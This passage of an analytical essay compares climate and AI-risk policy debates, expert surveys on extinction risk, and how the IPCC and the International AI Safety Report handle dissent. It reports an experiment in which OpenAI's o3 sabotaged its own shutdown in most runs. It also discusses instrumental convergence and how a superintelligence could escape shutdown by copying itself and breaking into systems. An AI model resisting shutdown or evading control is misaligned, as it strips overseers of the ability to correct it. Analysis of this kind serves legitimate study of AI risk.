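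The waiting test mostly supports Casper and colleagues. A duty to report accidents is cheap and easy to repeal, so there is less to lose by acting early, and the reports make later study more likely to find an answer. Still, they probably understate the costs. They call the downside of making companies register large models "practically negligible", but an independent assessment of every advanced model would cost much more than a registration form. Companies also worry that a process rule will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded legislators, and that this is how a democracy should work.

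They also try to discredit the other side by association. They print statements by a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, the climate sceptic Fred Singer in 1990 and Lofgren's group in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three are hard to tell apart. The similarity shows that the wording is old, but Lofgren could still be right about the evidence or sincere in her doubts. Their complaint that five of the Stanford-led article's 17 authors did not list company ties is a fair criticism of the disclosure, but it does not rebut the article's argument.

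Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University raise a more basic problem. They say that estimating the probability of catastrophe from AGI is not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate it. That would seem to make the waiting test useless, but a government does not need an exact probability. Rearranging the formula gives the point at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

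p = c ÷ [c + (a − b)H]

If the harm is 100, protection costs 1 and delay would let half the avoidable harm happen, this comes to 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent. The government then only has to judge whether the danger is more or less likely than that. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody has the data to judge even this much. But holding back for lack of an estimate is still a choice, and it is sensible only if the danger is unlikely or late action would work nearly as well.

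The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, described the problem in January 2025 as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave it too late to protect anyone. The experts mentioned two ways to ease the dilemma: agreeing in advance on which findings would trigger which measures, and requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

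Five months later, the two sides in the dispute over evidence moved closer together. After his veto, Newsom had asked three scholars, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on rules for the most advanced models. Bommasani, one of Li's co-authors, became a lead writer of the group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The group nevertheless rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, and accepted careful forecasts and simulations too. It cited tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings, where companies had learned of dangers early and the public had no reliable way to find out what they knew.

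The California group recommended more public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting serious incidents, all of which resemble goals on Casper and colleagues' list. So these researchers now agree fairly widely on rules that produce evidence. Their harder disagreement is over how much evidence would justify stopping a developer from building or releasing a model.

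### A forecast of politicised scepticism

Yampolskiy borrows a distinction from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Intellectual scepticism aims at better understanding, while politicised scepticism has other motives. In 2018 Baum saw only hints of politicised scepticism about superintelligence, since nobody was running advertising campaigns and most sceptics argued in good faith. He thought this could change once regulation threatened large profits.

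Baum expected such a campaign to be unusually effective because the best-placed experts would be the people building the technology, as if tobacco growers were the ones studying cancer. Doubt was also already common among AI researchers who remembered earlier disappointments. Experiments could not easily settle the matter, and several of the companies involved controlled social networks or search engines. He also described a different strategy, in which companies would express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation.

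Baum was largely right about the money. Andreessen Horowitz, Casado's firm, helped fund the campaign against strict state AI laws that began in 2025. Casado may well believe what he wrote, but his argument also protects his firm's investments. President Trump's "hoax" posts in September 2026 were plainly political, though they came from a politician rather than a company's publicists. Most leading developers chose the strategy of expressing concern.

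Technology companies still use the older argument, however. According to Kayser-Bril, experts for Meta and YouTube told a court in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction, a harm that plaintiffs said had already happened.

Baum's prediction about effectiveness has been the least accurate so far. Some of the experts he expected to raise doubts about AI risk, including Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon, warned about it instead, and Coxon's warning spread on a social network whose owner also owns an AI company. Americans grew more worried about AI between 2023 and 2026. Scepticism may have had more influence on legislators than on the public, because legislators need only a respectable reason to put off a vote.

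### How to recognise a delaying request

The assumptions behind the waiting test suggest four signs that a call for more research is sincere. It should state a question that research can answer, because otherwise waiting saves nothing. It should set a deadline, because the harm from delay grows. It should name the finding that would trigger action, because the test assumes that a government acts once it learns the danger is real. The researchers also need independent funding and access to the evidence, or nobody can trust their answer.

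Bush's climate programme and Newsom's request for advice both followed the rejection of a binding rule, so they make a fair comparison.

| Sign | Bush's research programme, 2001 to 2003 | Newsom's request, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated question | Broad: reduce uncertainty about the climate | Partly clear: what rules the evidence supports |
| Deadline | Dates for research reports, but no policy review until 2012 | Final report nine months after the veto |
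| Trigger for action | Only a general reference to "sound science" | None in writing |
| Independence and access | Government scientists, with White House editing | Academics, without access to companies' private evidence |

In February 2003 a National Academy panel reviewed the climate programme's draft plan and found no clear timetables or criteria for measuring progress. The final plan that July was better and promised 21 reports. But Philip Cooney, a White House official and former lobbyist for the American Petroleum Institute, was editing the programme's documents to make the science look less certain, as The New York Times revealed in 2005. Bush had promised to consider further measures if progress was too slow and the science justified them, but not until 2012, when he would have been out of office for three years. Many of the scientists were sincere, but Bush used their work as a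 reason not to set limits on emissions.

Newsom's request looks less like a delaying tactic, mostly because of what followed. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. An observer in 2024 would have had reason for suspicion, because the request didn't commit him to signing such a law and Li had her own AI company. The year's delay also produced a weaker law. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, whereas SB 53 lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

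## How far experts agree on each danger

Whether a government should wait for more research depends partly on how likely the danger is, which officials usually ask experts to judge. Almost all climate experts agree that people are warming the planet, but they have disagreed widely about how much harm this will do and how fast to cut emissions. People who cite a "consensus" often treat these as one question. AI researchers disagree about the cause of the danger as well, since some doubt that a machine would ever pursue aims of its own.

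### Counting papers on the cause of warming

In 2004 Naomi Oreskes published the first well-known measurement of agreement among climate scientists. She read the abstracts of 928 papers and checked each against the IPCC's view that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming. John Cook and colleagues published a larger count in 2013, as did Mark Lynas and colleagues in 2021.

| Count | Papers | What counted as agreement | Result |
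|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes, 2004 | 928 abstracts, 1993 to 2003 | Accepting the IPCC's view, openly or by implication | 75% agreed, 25% took no position, none disagreed |
| Cook, 2013 | 11,944 abstracts, 1991 to 2011 | Endorsing human-caused warming, among papers that took a position | 97% |
| Lynas, 2021 | 3,000 papers sampled from 88,125, 2012 to 2020 | Not disputing human-caused warming | Over 99% |

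Benny Peiser, a British anthropologist, claimed to have found 34 abstracts in Oreskes's sample that doubted the consensus, but later conceded that only one did. Critics of Cook's count had stronger grounds. Two-thirds of its abstracts took no position, and the volunteers who rated them came from a website that Cook had founded to rebut climate sceptics. David Legates, a climatologist at the University of Delaware, pointed out that only 41 of the abstracts stated that people had caused most of the warming. The economist Richard Tol found the ratings inconsistent, though he accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

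Legates's number is correct, but a paper on wheat yields has little reason to state what share of the warming people caused. Cook's group also asked the papers' authors to rate their own work. Among papers rated by their authors as taking a position, 97 percent again endorsed human-caused warming, so biased volunteers don't explain the result. Lynas's figure calls for more caution because his main method counted papers that took no position as agreeing. His group also calculated the share among only the papers that took a position, and it was still above 99 percent.

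Agreement among scientists about climate change grew over time. In 1991, Gallup surveyed 400 American earth and atmospheric scientists. By the usual account, about two-thirds thought human-caused warming was under way, and about a tenth disagreed. It may be fairer to compare expert agreement on AI risk today with that poll than with the later counts for climate.

### Disagreement about the damage

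Counting papers cannot show how much warming or harm scientists expect. To find out how much warming they expected, Granger Morgan and David Keith of Carnegie Mellon University held long interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists, which they published in 1995. Each scientist gave a full range of probabilities for climate sensitivity. Most centred their estimates somewhere between 2 and 4 °C. One also expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet, but was almost certain that the figure was close to 0.3 °C.

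A year earlier, William Nordhaus had surveyed 19 economists, natural scientists and other specialists about the damage from warming. If the world warmed by 3 °C by 2090, the median respondent expected it to lose about 2 percent of its economic output, but answers ranged from 0 to 21 percent. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists. The groups were small, so the ratio is rough, but the gap is still large enough to matter. The economists were thinking mostly of farms and factories, which can adapt, while the natural scientists were more worried about ecosystems, which may not.

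People who expect the same damage can still disagree about policy. Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the subject for the British government in 2006, discounted future harm by about 1.4 percent a year, so $100 of damage a century away counted as about $25 today. At 5 percent, closer to Nordhaus's rate, the same damage counts as less than $1. Stern therefore wanted deep cuts soon, while Nordhaus preferred a carbon price that started low and rose. Both supported putting a price on emissions, as did the more than 3,500 American economists who signed a 2019 statement in favour of a carbon tax.

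### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The main evidence on AI researchers' opinions is already old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people, or 15 percent, replied. Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

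| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row shows how rough these numbers are. The median for extinction through losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though losing control is only one of those routes. Wording mattered even more for dates. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give them an even chance of doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply until 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the researchers asked.

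The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On a separate question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 58 percent also gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. One in ten put that chance at 25 percent or more.

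Eighty-five percent of the researchers did not reply, so worried people could have skewed the result by replying more often. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method, gives good reason to doubt that they produced the headline figure. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median of 5 percent as everyone else. The median was much higher among people who chose to attend a debate on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study of an audience at Harvard University, used a similar question and found a median answer between 40 and 60 percent before the event.

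AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 survey as its measure of expert opinion. It also put the same question to 241 AI models, but their answers are not independent evidence because models learn from what people write.

Opinion has probably moved since 2023, but nobody has measured the change well. In a 2023 survey, about 35 percent of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show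 how many people changed their minds. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow development (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). That September, the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Such statements show that many well-placed people are worried, but they don't show how many colleagues agree, because people choose whether to sign or speak.

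### Specialists and forecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but few have any training in forecasting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared the forecasts of 80 experts on various dangers with those of 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests. The AI experts gave a median chance of about 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave about 0.4 percent. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, but the two groups hardly moved towards each other.

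The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to find the source of their disagreement. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was still about 20 percent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 percent. The groups were much closer over a thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30 percent chance and the worried group a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a drastic fall in population or well-being. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about how soon the harm would come.

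It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions resolved within a year or two, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. Their disagreement matters for policy because, in the last example of the waiting test, waiting stopped being worthwhile at a risk of about 2 percent. A government would therefore act if it believed the AI experts and wait if it believed the superforecasters.

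All these figures predate ChatGPT or come from the year after its release, so they reflect past opinion. Even a better forecast of progress would not settle how dangerous AI is. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks AI's skill at programming, mathematics and research has made it plausible that AI systems will design their own successors, but argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for judging what would follow.

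### Tool or agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied the beliefs behind experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, known informally as "P(doom)". He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10 percent) answered. Respondents tended towards one of two views. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought people could always turn them off, and wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Others saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would come to protect itself.

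More than three-quarters of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42 percent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Even a researcher who puts the danger at one in a thousand can agree with the first statement, so broad agreement with it doesn't show that most respondents think a catastrophe is likely.

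Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Some 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to Bostrom's point about AIs staying switched on and acquiring resources. Among people who knew the research on supervising systems more capable than their overseers, 15 percent thought humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

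The evidence for Field's explanation is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Worry could also be what leads people to read about safety in the first place. Field tested whether reading changes opinions by giving participants one of four short passages, three of which warned about dangerous technology, and found no clear effect. A short passage is a weak test, but the result counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, which a sceptic could equally use to explain their fear.

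### How the two disagreements differ

| Question | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cause real? | At least 97% of papers that take a position agree | 51% of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control |
| How large is the harm? | Nordhaus's natural scientists expected 20 to 30 times the damage that economists did | Medians of 5% to 10% for extinction or similar in 2023, with individual answers from near zero to near certainty |
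| What should people do? | Wide support for pricing carbon, long disputes over how fast to cut | 70% wanted more priority for safety research in 2023, with no agreement on the pace of AI |

By the time Cook counted papers, climate scientists who rejected the human cause were a small minority, but the AI sceptics include some of their field's most accomplished researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the work that made modern AI possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of the dangers, lists their published estimates of the chance of catastrophe as 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, 20 percent for Bengio and below 0.01 percent for LeCun. The three may not have meant quite the same outcome, but that hardly explains a gap of a thousand times or more.

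The outlying climate expert in 1995 and his colleagues were estimating the same quantity, so more measurements could narrow the gap between their estimates. LeCun and Hinton, by contrast, disagree about whether the process that would cause the catastrophe exists. Averaging their estimates gives a moderate figure that neither of them believes, so the median of 5 percent is a poor summary of what AI researchers think.

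### The dissenters' arguments

LeCun argues that people want power because evolution gave them that desire, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that a robot that destroyed everything in its path to fetch coffee would need designers who were both extremely talented and extremely careless. The usual reply is that a robot could resist being switched off even if nobody built in a desire for power, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

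In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research told OpenAI's model o3 that its computer would shut down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7. The model may have learned only to get past obstacles, but instrumental convergence doesn't require a wish to survive. The experiment weakens LeCun's claim that the behaviour won't appear unless someone programs it. It doesn't show that a machine could succeed against people who were trying to stop it.

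Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote out three common objections as premises and conclusions to see whether they held. They found little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The second objection they examined was the argument from human frailty, according to which AI could destroy humanity only if people designed, used or regulated it badly. On this view, people already have good reasons to guard against recklessness and malice, so they need not spend much on studying machine takeovers.

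Swoboda and colleagues reply that several groups could each behave responsibly and still create a danger when someone combined their work. If a defender of the argument counts that as a human failing too, then every technological disaster is one, and the advice to reduce human failings becomes empty. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying the scenarios that the defender would set aside.

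The last objection is that humanity will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and other AI researchers add that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues think the chances to stop a superintelligence after it is built would be worthless, because it could make money, break into computer systems and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They take more seriously the chance to stop before one is built, but developers would have to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading company joined the pause that the 2023 open letter requested.

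The reply about later chances is weaker than it looks. Swoboda and colleagues use Bostrom's definition, on which a superintelligence greatly exceeds people at virtually everything, including persuasion and planning, so it would outwit its overseers by definition. A system only somewhat better than people might try to escape and fail, which would alert everyone else. It is an open question whether such a failure would come first, and the definition can't be used to settle it. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

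Because Swoboda and colleagues chose arguments from the popular media, they did not address some stronger ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, because hospitals, courts and companies change slowly, and that this gives people time to keep control. This is a serious objection to the idea of a sudden takeover, but it is less convincing for AI research itself, where a company can use a new model the day it finishes training.

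### Whether "denial" is a fair word

Yampolskiy adapts the usual definition of climate denial to define AI risk denial as "unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He thinks the term matters because climate denial delayed government action, and AI could leave governments far less time to act. He compares global warming to a slow rise in machine intelligence, and a sudden rise to the temperature increasing by 100 degrees in a week. He also thinks it is unreasonable to deny all risk from AI, because someone could deliberately build a dangerous system.

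The definition of denial requires a consensus, and there isn't one on loss of control. Yampolskiy cites open letters with thousands of signatures, but signatures don't show how many people declined to sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, asserts a "broad consensus" that catastrophic misalignment is a significant threat. Part of its evidence is that 38 percent of surveyed researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most did not. When critics object that most AI researchers aren't worried, Yampolskiy replies that a vote cannot settle a scientific fact. That is true, but he cannot then call people deniers for disagreeing with a consensus.

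Yampolskiy sometimes describes doubts about superintelligence as denial rather than "scepticism". His example of the "more extreme faction" of deniers is the 2009 Asilomar panel, but the panel supported safety research, so it hardly refused to consider the danger.

Climate journalists had a similar argument about what to call people who reject mainstream climate science. In 2015 the Associated Press told its writers to avoid both "skeptics" and "deniers", partly because "denier" recalls Holocaust denial. But "denial" fits the climate case better, because it describes people who reject measurements that anyone can inspect, while LeCun rejects a prediction about machines that nobody has built.

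It is fair to call it denial when someone insists that AI systems never act against their makers' wishes, since Anthropic and others have documented cases in which they did. The word also fits President Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, if he meant that the people warning of it are making it up. In an anonymised 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, few of whom had anything to gain by sounding alarmed, more than half gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

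## Dissent inside the assessment bodies: climate from 1990, AI from 2024

Governments learn what experts think mainly through assessment bodies, which have to combine hundreds of scientists' views into one text. The IPCC has published such texts on climate since 1990, and a group led by Yoshua Bengio has done so for AI since 2024. Both have had to decide how to handle members who disagree.

### How the IPCC agrees on a text

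The IPCC does no research of its own. For each assessment, member governments agree on an outline, then they and other organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists chooses the authors. Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the bureau looks for expertise in the topic and a balance of regions, disciplines, institutions and sexes. The authors send a first draft to other experts and a second to experts and governments, and they must answer every comment. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors and received more than 78,000 comments.

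Authors do not vote when they disagree. They keep discussing until they find wording they can all accept, or they describe the competing interpretations. They also rate the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and their agreement about it (low, medium or high), and combine the two into a level of confidence. Where they can estimate a probability, they use words with fixed meanings. This lets readers follow how the IPCC's view of the human role in warming changed:

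| Report | Conclusion | Meaning of the term |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection unlikely for a decade or more | No fixed scale |
| 1995 | "Discernible" human influence | No fixed scale |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most recent warming | 66 to 90% |
| 2007 | "Very likely" | Over 90% |
| 2013 | People "extremely likely" the main cause | At least 95% |
| 2021 | Human influence "unequivocal" | Stated as fact |

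Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, but they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Their delegates meet for about a week, and any delegation can object to a sentence. The authors can refuse wording that conflicts with their chapters. If delegates still cannot agree, the rules allow a country to have its differing view recorded, but delegates often drop the disputed passage instead. In Berlin in 2014, they removed several graphs that showed emissions by country income group. The authors kept the material in the longer report, which far fewer officials read.

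### One adjective in Madrid

In November 1995, delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to approve the science summary of the IPCC's second assessment. The hardest passage drew on chapter 8, which dealt with whether people had caused the observed warming. The chapter's lead author was Benjamin Santer of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. New studies had compared the pattern of temperature changes, across the globe and at different heights in the atmosphere, with the patterns models predicted for greenhouse gases and other pollution, and the match was improving.

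The scientists proposed to report an "appreciable" human influence. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, fought for weaker wording. After trying many other adjectives, the meeting settled on "discernible", which Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, had suggested. The agreed sentence was "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

Santer revised Chapter 8 in early December to address governments' comments on the October draft and further points delegates had raised in Madrid. He also cut its concluding summary, because no other chapter had both an opening and a concluding summary. This removed some of the draft's most cautious sentences. One had stated that no study had positively attributed any of the warming to people. Another gave "We do not know" as the best answer to when scientists would identify a human effect.

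The following spring, the Global Climate Coalition accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". On 12 June 1996, The Wall Street Journal published Frederick Seitz's article "A Major Deception on 'Global Warming'". Seitz, a physicist, was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences and had later overseen research grants for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. He counted more than 15 sections of the chapter that had been changed or deleted after the scientists approved it, and wrote that he had never witnessed "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process".

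Santer and about 40 colleagues replied in the same newspaper on 25 June. They wrote that IPCC rules required them to respond to review comments, and that about a fifth of the published chapter still dealt with uncertainties. Seitz had not worked on the report, attended the Madrid meeting, or contacted the chapter's lead authors before accusing them. Bolin and the two heads of the science working group wrote separately that the changes had followed IPCC procedures and that nobody had altered the text for political reasons. The newspaper shortened both letters, so the American Meteorological Society printed them in full.

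Seitz was right that cautious sentences had been removed after the last round of expert review, but he had no evidence of deception. The scientists who wrote the chapter stood by it, and the published version still included a warning that the global temperature record was not compelling proof of cause and effect. Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider, himself an IPCC author, studied the dispute in 2001 and found that Santer had broken no rule, partly because the rules hardly covered revisions at that stage. By then the IPCC had added review editors, who check how authors deal with comments. Later assessments supported the Madrid sentence with growing confidence.

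### Complaints that the IPCC was too cautious

Other critics thought the IPCC understated the danger. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. Satellites had recently shown glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica speeding up, which ice models could not yet reproduce. The IPCC therefore left any further acceleration out of the range and said it could not give an upper limit. Many readers noticed only the numbers, which looked more reassuring than the 9 to 88 cm in the 2001 report. James Hansen complained that year of "scientific reticence". By 2013 the models had improved enough to include faster ice flow, and the range rose to between 26 and 82 cm.

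Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that this was part of a pattern. They reviewed comparisons of earlier projections with what later happened, and found that scientists had underestimated changes such as sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic ice more often than they had overestimated them. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it mainly to scientists' professional habits of valuing restraint and demanding stronger proof for dramatic claims than for others.

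The argument that the IPCC understates climate change is based on a small number of projections, and the IPCC has also overstated it. Its 2007 volume on impacts gave an impossibly early date for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers. The case for understatement is fairly strong for ice and sea level but weaker for global temperature, where the projections have been close to what was observed.

A consensus rule can have the same effect even when nobody is timid. Suppose ten authors each estimate how far the sea could rise, and their answers range from 50 to 150 cm. All ten would agree that the rise could reach at least 50 cm, but only one would agree that it could reach 150 cm. The agreed statement is true, and it misleads only readers who take 50 cm as the authors' best estimate. The rule also prevents false reassurance, because the more worried authors would never agree that the rise will stay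 below 50 cm.

Two researchers made well-known withdrawals because they thought the IPCC too alarming. Chris Landsea, an American hurricane researcher, left in January 2005 because the lead author of his chapter had publicly linked warming to stronger hurricanes, a link Landsea thought the evidence did not support. Richard Tol, the economist who had criticised Cook's count of papers, took his name off the summary of the 2014 volume on impacts because he found it alarmist, but remained an author of the economics chapter.

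### An AI report that no government approves

In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that oversight of AI should start with something like the IPCC, according to Slashdot. The next month, governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific report. The UK government provided much of the report's staff, and when it announced the guiding principles in early 2024, it described them as inspired by bodies such as the IPCC.

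*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that about 30 writers produce the text and outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel of government nominees. The writers use the comments "where appropriate", and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility. The organisers left out the IPCC's last step, so governments can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. The report makes no policy recommendations.

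| Edition | Who nominated the advisory panel | Where readers find the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 30 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU and UN | In the chapters, and on a page of named "differing views" |
| January 2025 | The same, plus the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | In the chapters, with a general statement that the experts disagree |
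| February 2026 | The same, without the United States | In the chapters |

Nominating a panel member is a weaker endorsement than approving a text, and each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views. Still, the United States was deliberately absent in 2026.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists only one person on its page of differing views, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, who thought the tone "excessively negative". He worried that officials would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and so become less attentive. He also wanted more on education, democratic processes and human rights. Seoighe may have been passing on other people's concerns as well as his own, since Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025) reports that he described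 his role as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts.

There was only one named objection from the panel of 32, but the 2024 contributors wrote that they disagreed about AI on questions "minor and major", and the 2025 contributors repeated the phrase. Sayash Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition, and its senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, whose views on catastrophe are far apart. The writers put the sceptics' case near the start of the section on loss of control, although a sceptic might suspect Bengio, one of the more worried researchers, of slanting the text. They write that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible while others consider them likely enough to deserve attention, and they trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them.

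This is more informative than a compromise sentence would be, but "some experts" could mean a handful of people or hundreds. The section gives no probability for loss of control and no level of confidence like the IPCC's, so officials have to turn to opinion surveys to learn how common each view is. The 2026 report added forecasts of AI's capabilities and scenarios for 2030 to help with this kind of uncertainty. It also narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced systems and dropped separate treatment of bias, privacy and copyright, which was roughly the opposite of what Seoighe had asked for.

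AI assessments go out of date faster than climate ones. Writing of the first full *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio (2025) admitted in the report that he had thought this breakthrough was out of reach until recently, and added a note telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed the risks. The IPCC takes between five and eight years to complete a full assessment. An AI panel that worked at that pace would describe systems that nobody used any more, and its estimates would usually be too low even if its members were not cautious.

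### The United Nations panel and other plans

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly set up the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States called for a vote on its members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers. This dissent was about who should assess AI, and it came before the panel had assessed anything. The panel's first report was due at a UN meeting in Geneva that July.

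*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from the University of Oxford, had suggested different rules for such a panel. The panel would publish notes of dissent, and an advisory council could amend its report by a two-thirds majority, so one or two governments could not block a finding. Under that rule, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait could not have held up the meeting in Madrid over an adjective. A large bloc of countries could still have changed the scientific findings, unless the panel's authors could refuse changes, as IPCC authors can.

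Bommasani thinks the AI safety report is the best available summary of the evidence but that nobody is trying to form a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to form one. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, which would make the process more inclusive than a panel. He concedes that the conference relies heavily on industry money and that many participants work for AI companies, which he would handle with conflict-of-interest rules. A larger weakness is that governments would have no part in the result. Having governments approve a report line by line is slow, but it makes the findings awkward for them to disown.

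A government can still disown a summary that its delegates approved. American delegates approved the IPCC's science summary in January 2001, and by May the staff of the new president, George W. Bush, were asking the National Academy of Sciences for a second opinion.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts liked the idea of a body that would compare independent models of AI risk, as the IPCC does for climate. But they thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that wanted conservative estimates, and they warned that an AI body would face similar pressure from companies and governments with much to lose.

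The Madrid meeting supports their claim about government pressure. They may be only half right about why estimates were low. Scientists left faster ice flow out of the 2007 range because they lacked a good model of it, and Brysse and colleagues put most of the blame on researchers' own habits. Shielding an AI panel from governments would not remove these causes. Publishing the full range of its members' estimates might help more, because they would not have to agree on one number.

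### Whether governments exaggerate one danger and dismiss the other

The climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That? published *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* on 4 December 2026. The article argues instead that national interests largely determine how far governments depart from the scientific assessments, "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal".

The claim has some support if it refers to speeches. President Biden repeatedly called climate change an existential threat to humanity, although the IPCC has never predicted human extinction. President Trump called AI danger a hoax, a broader dismissal than Bengio's experts would make.

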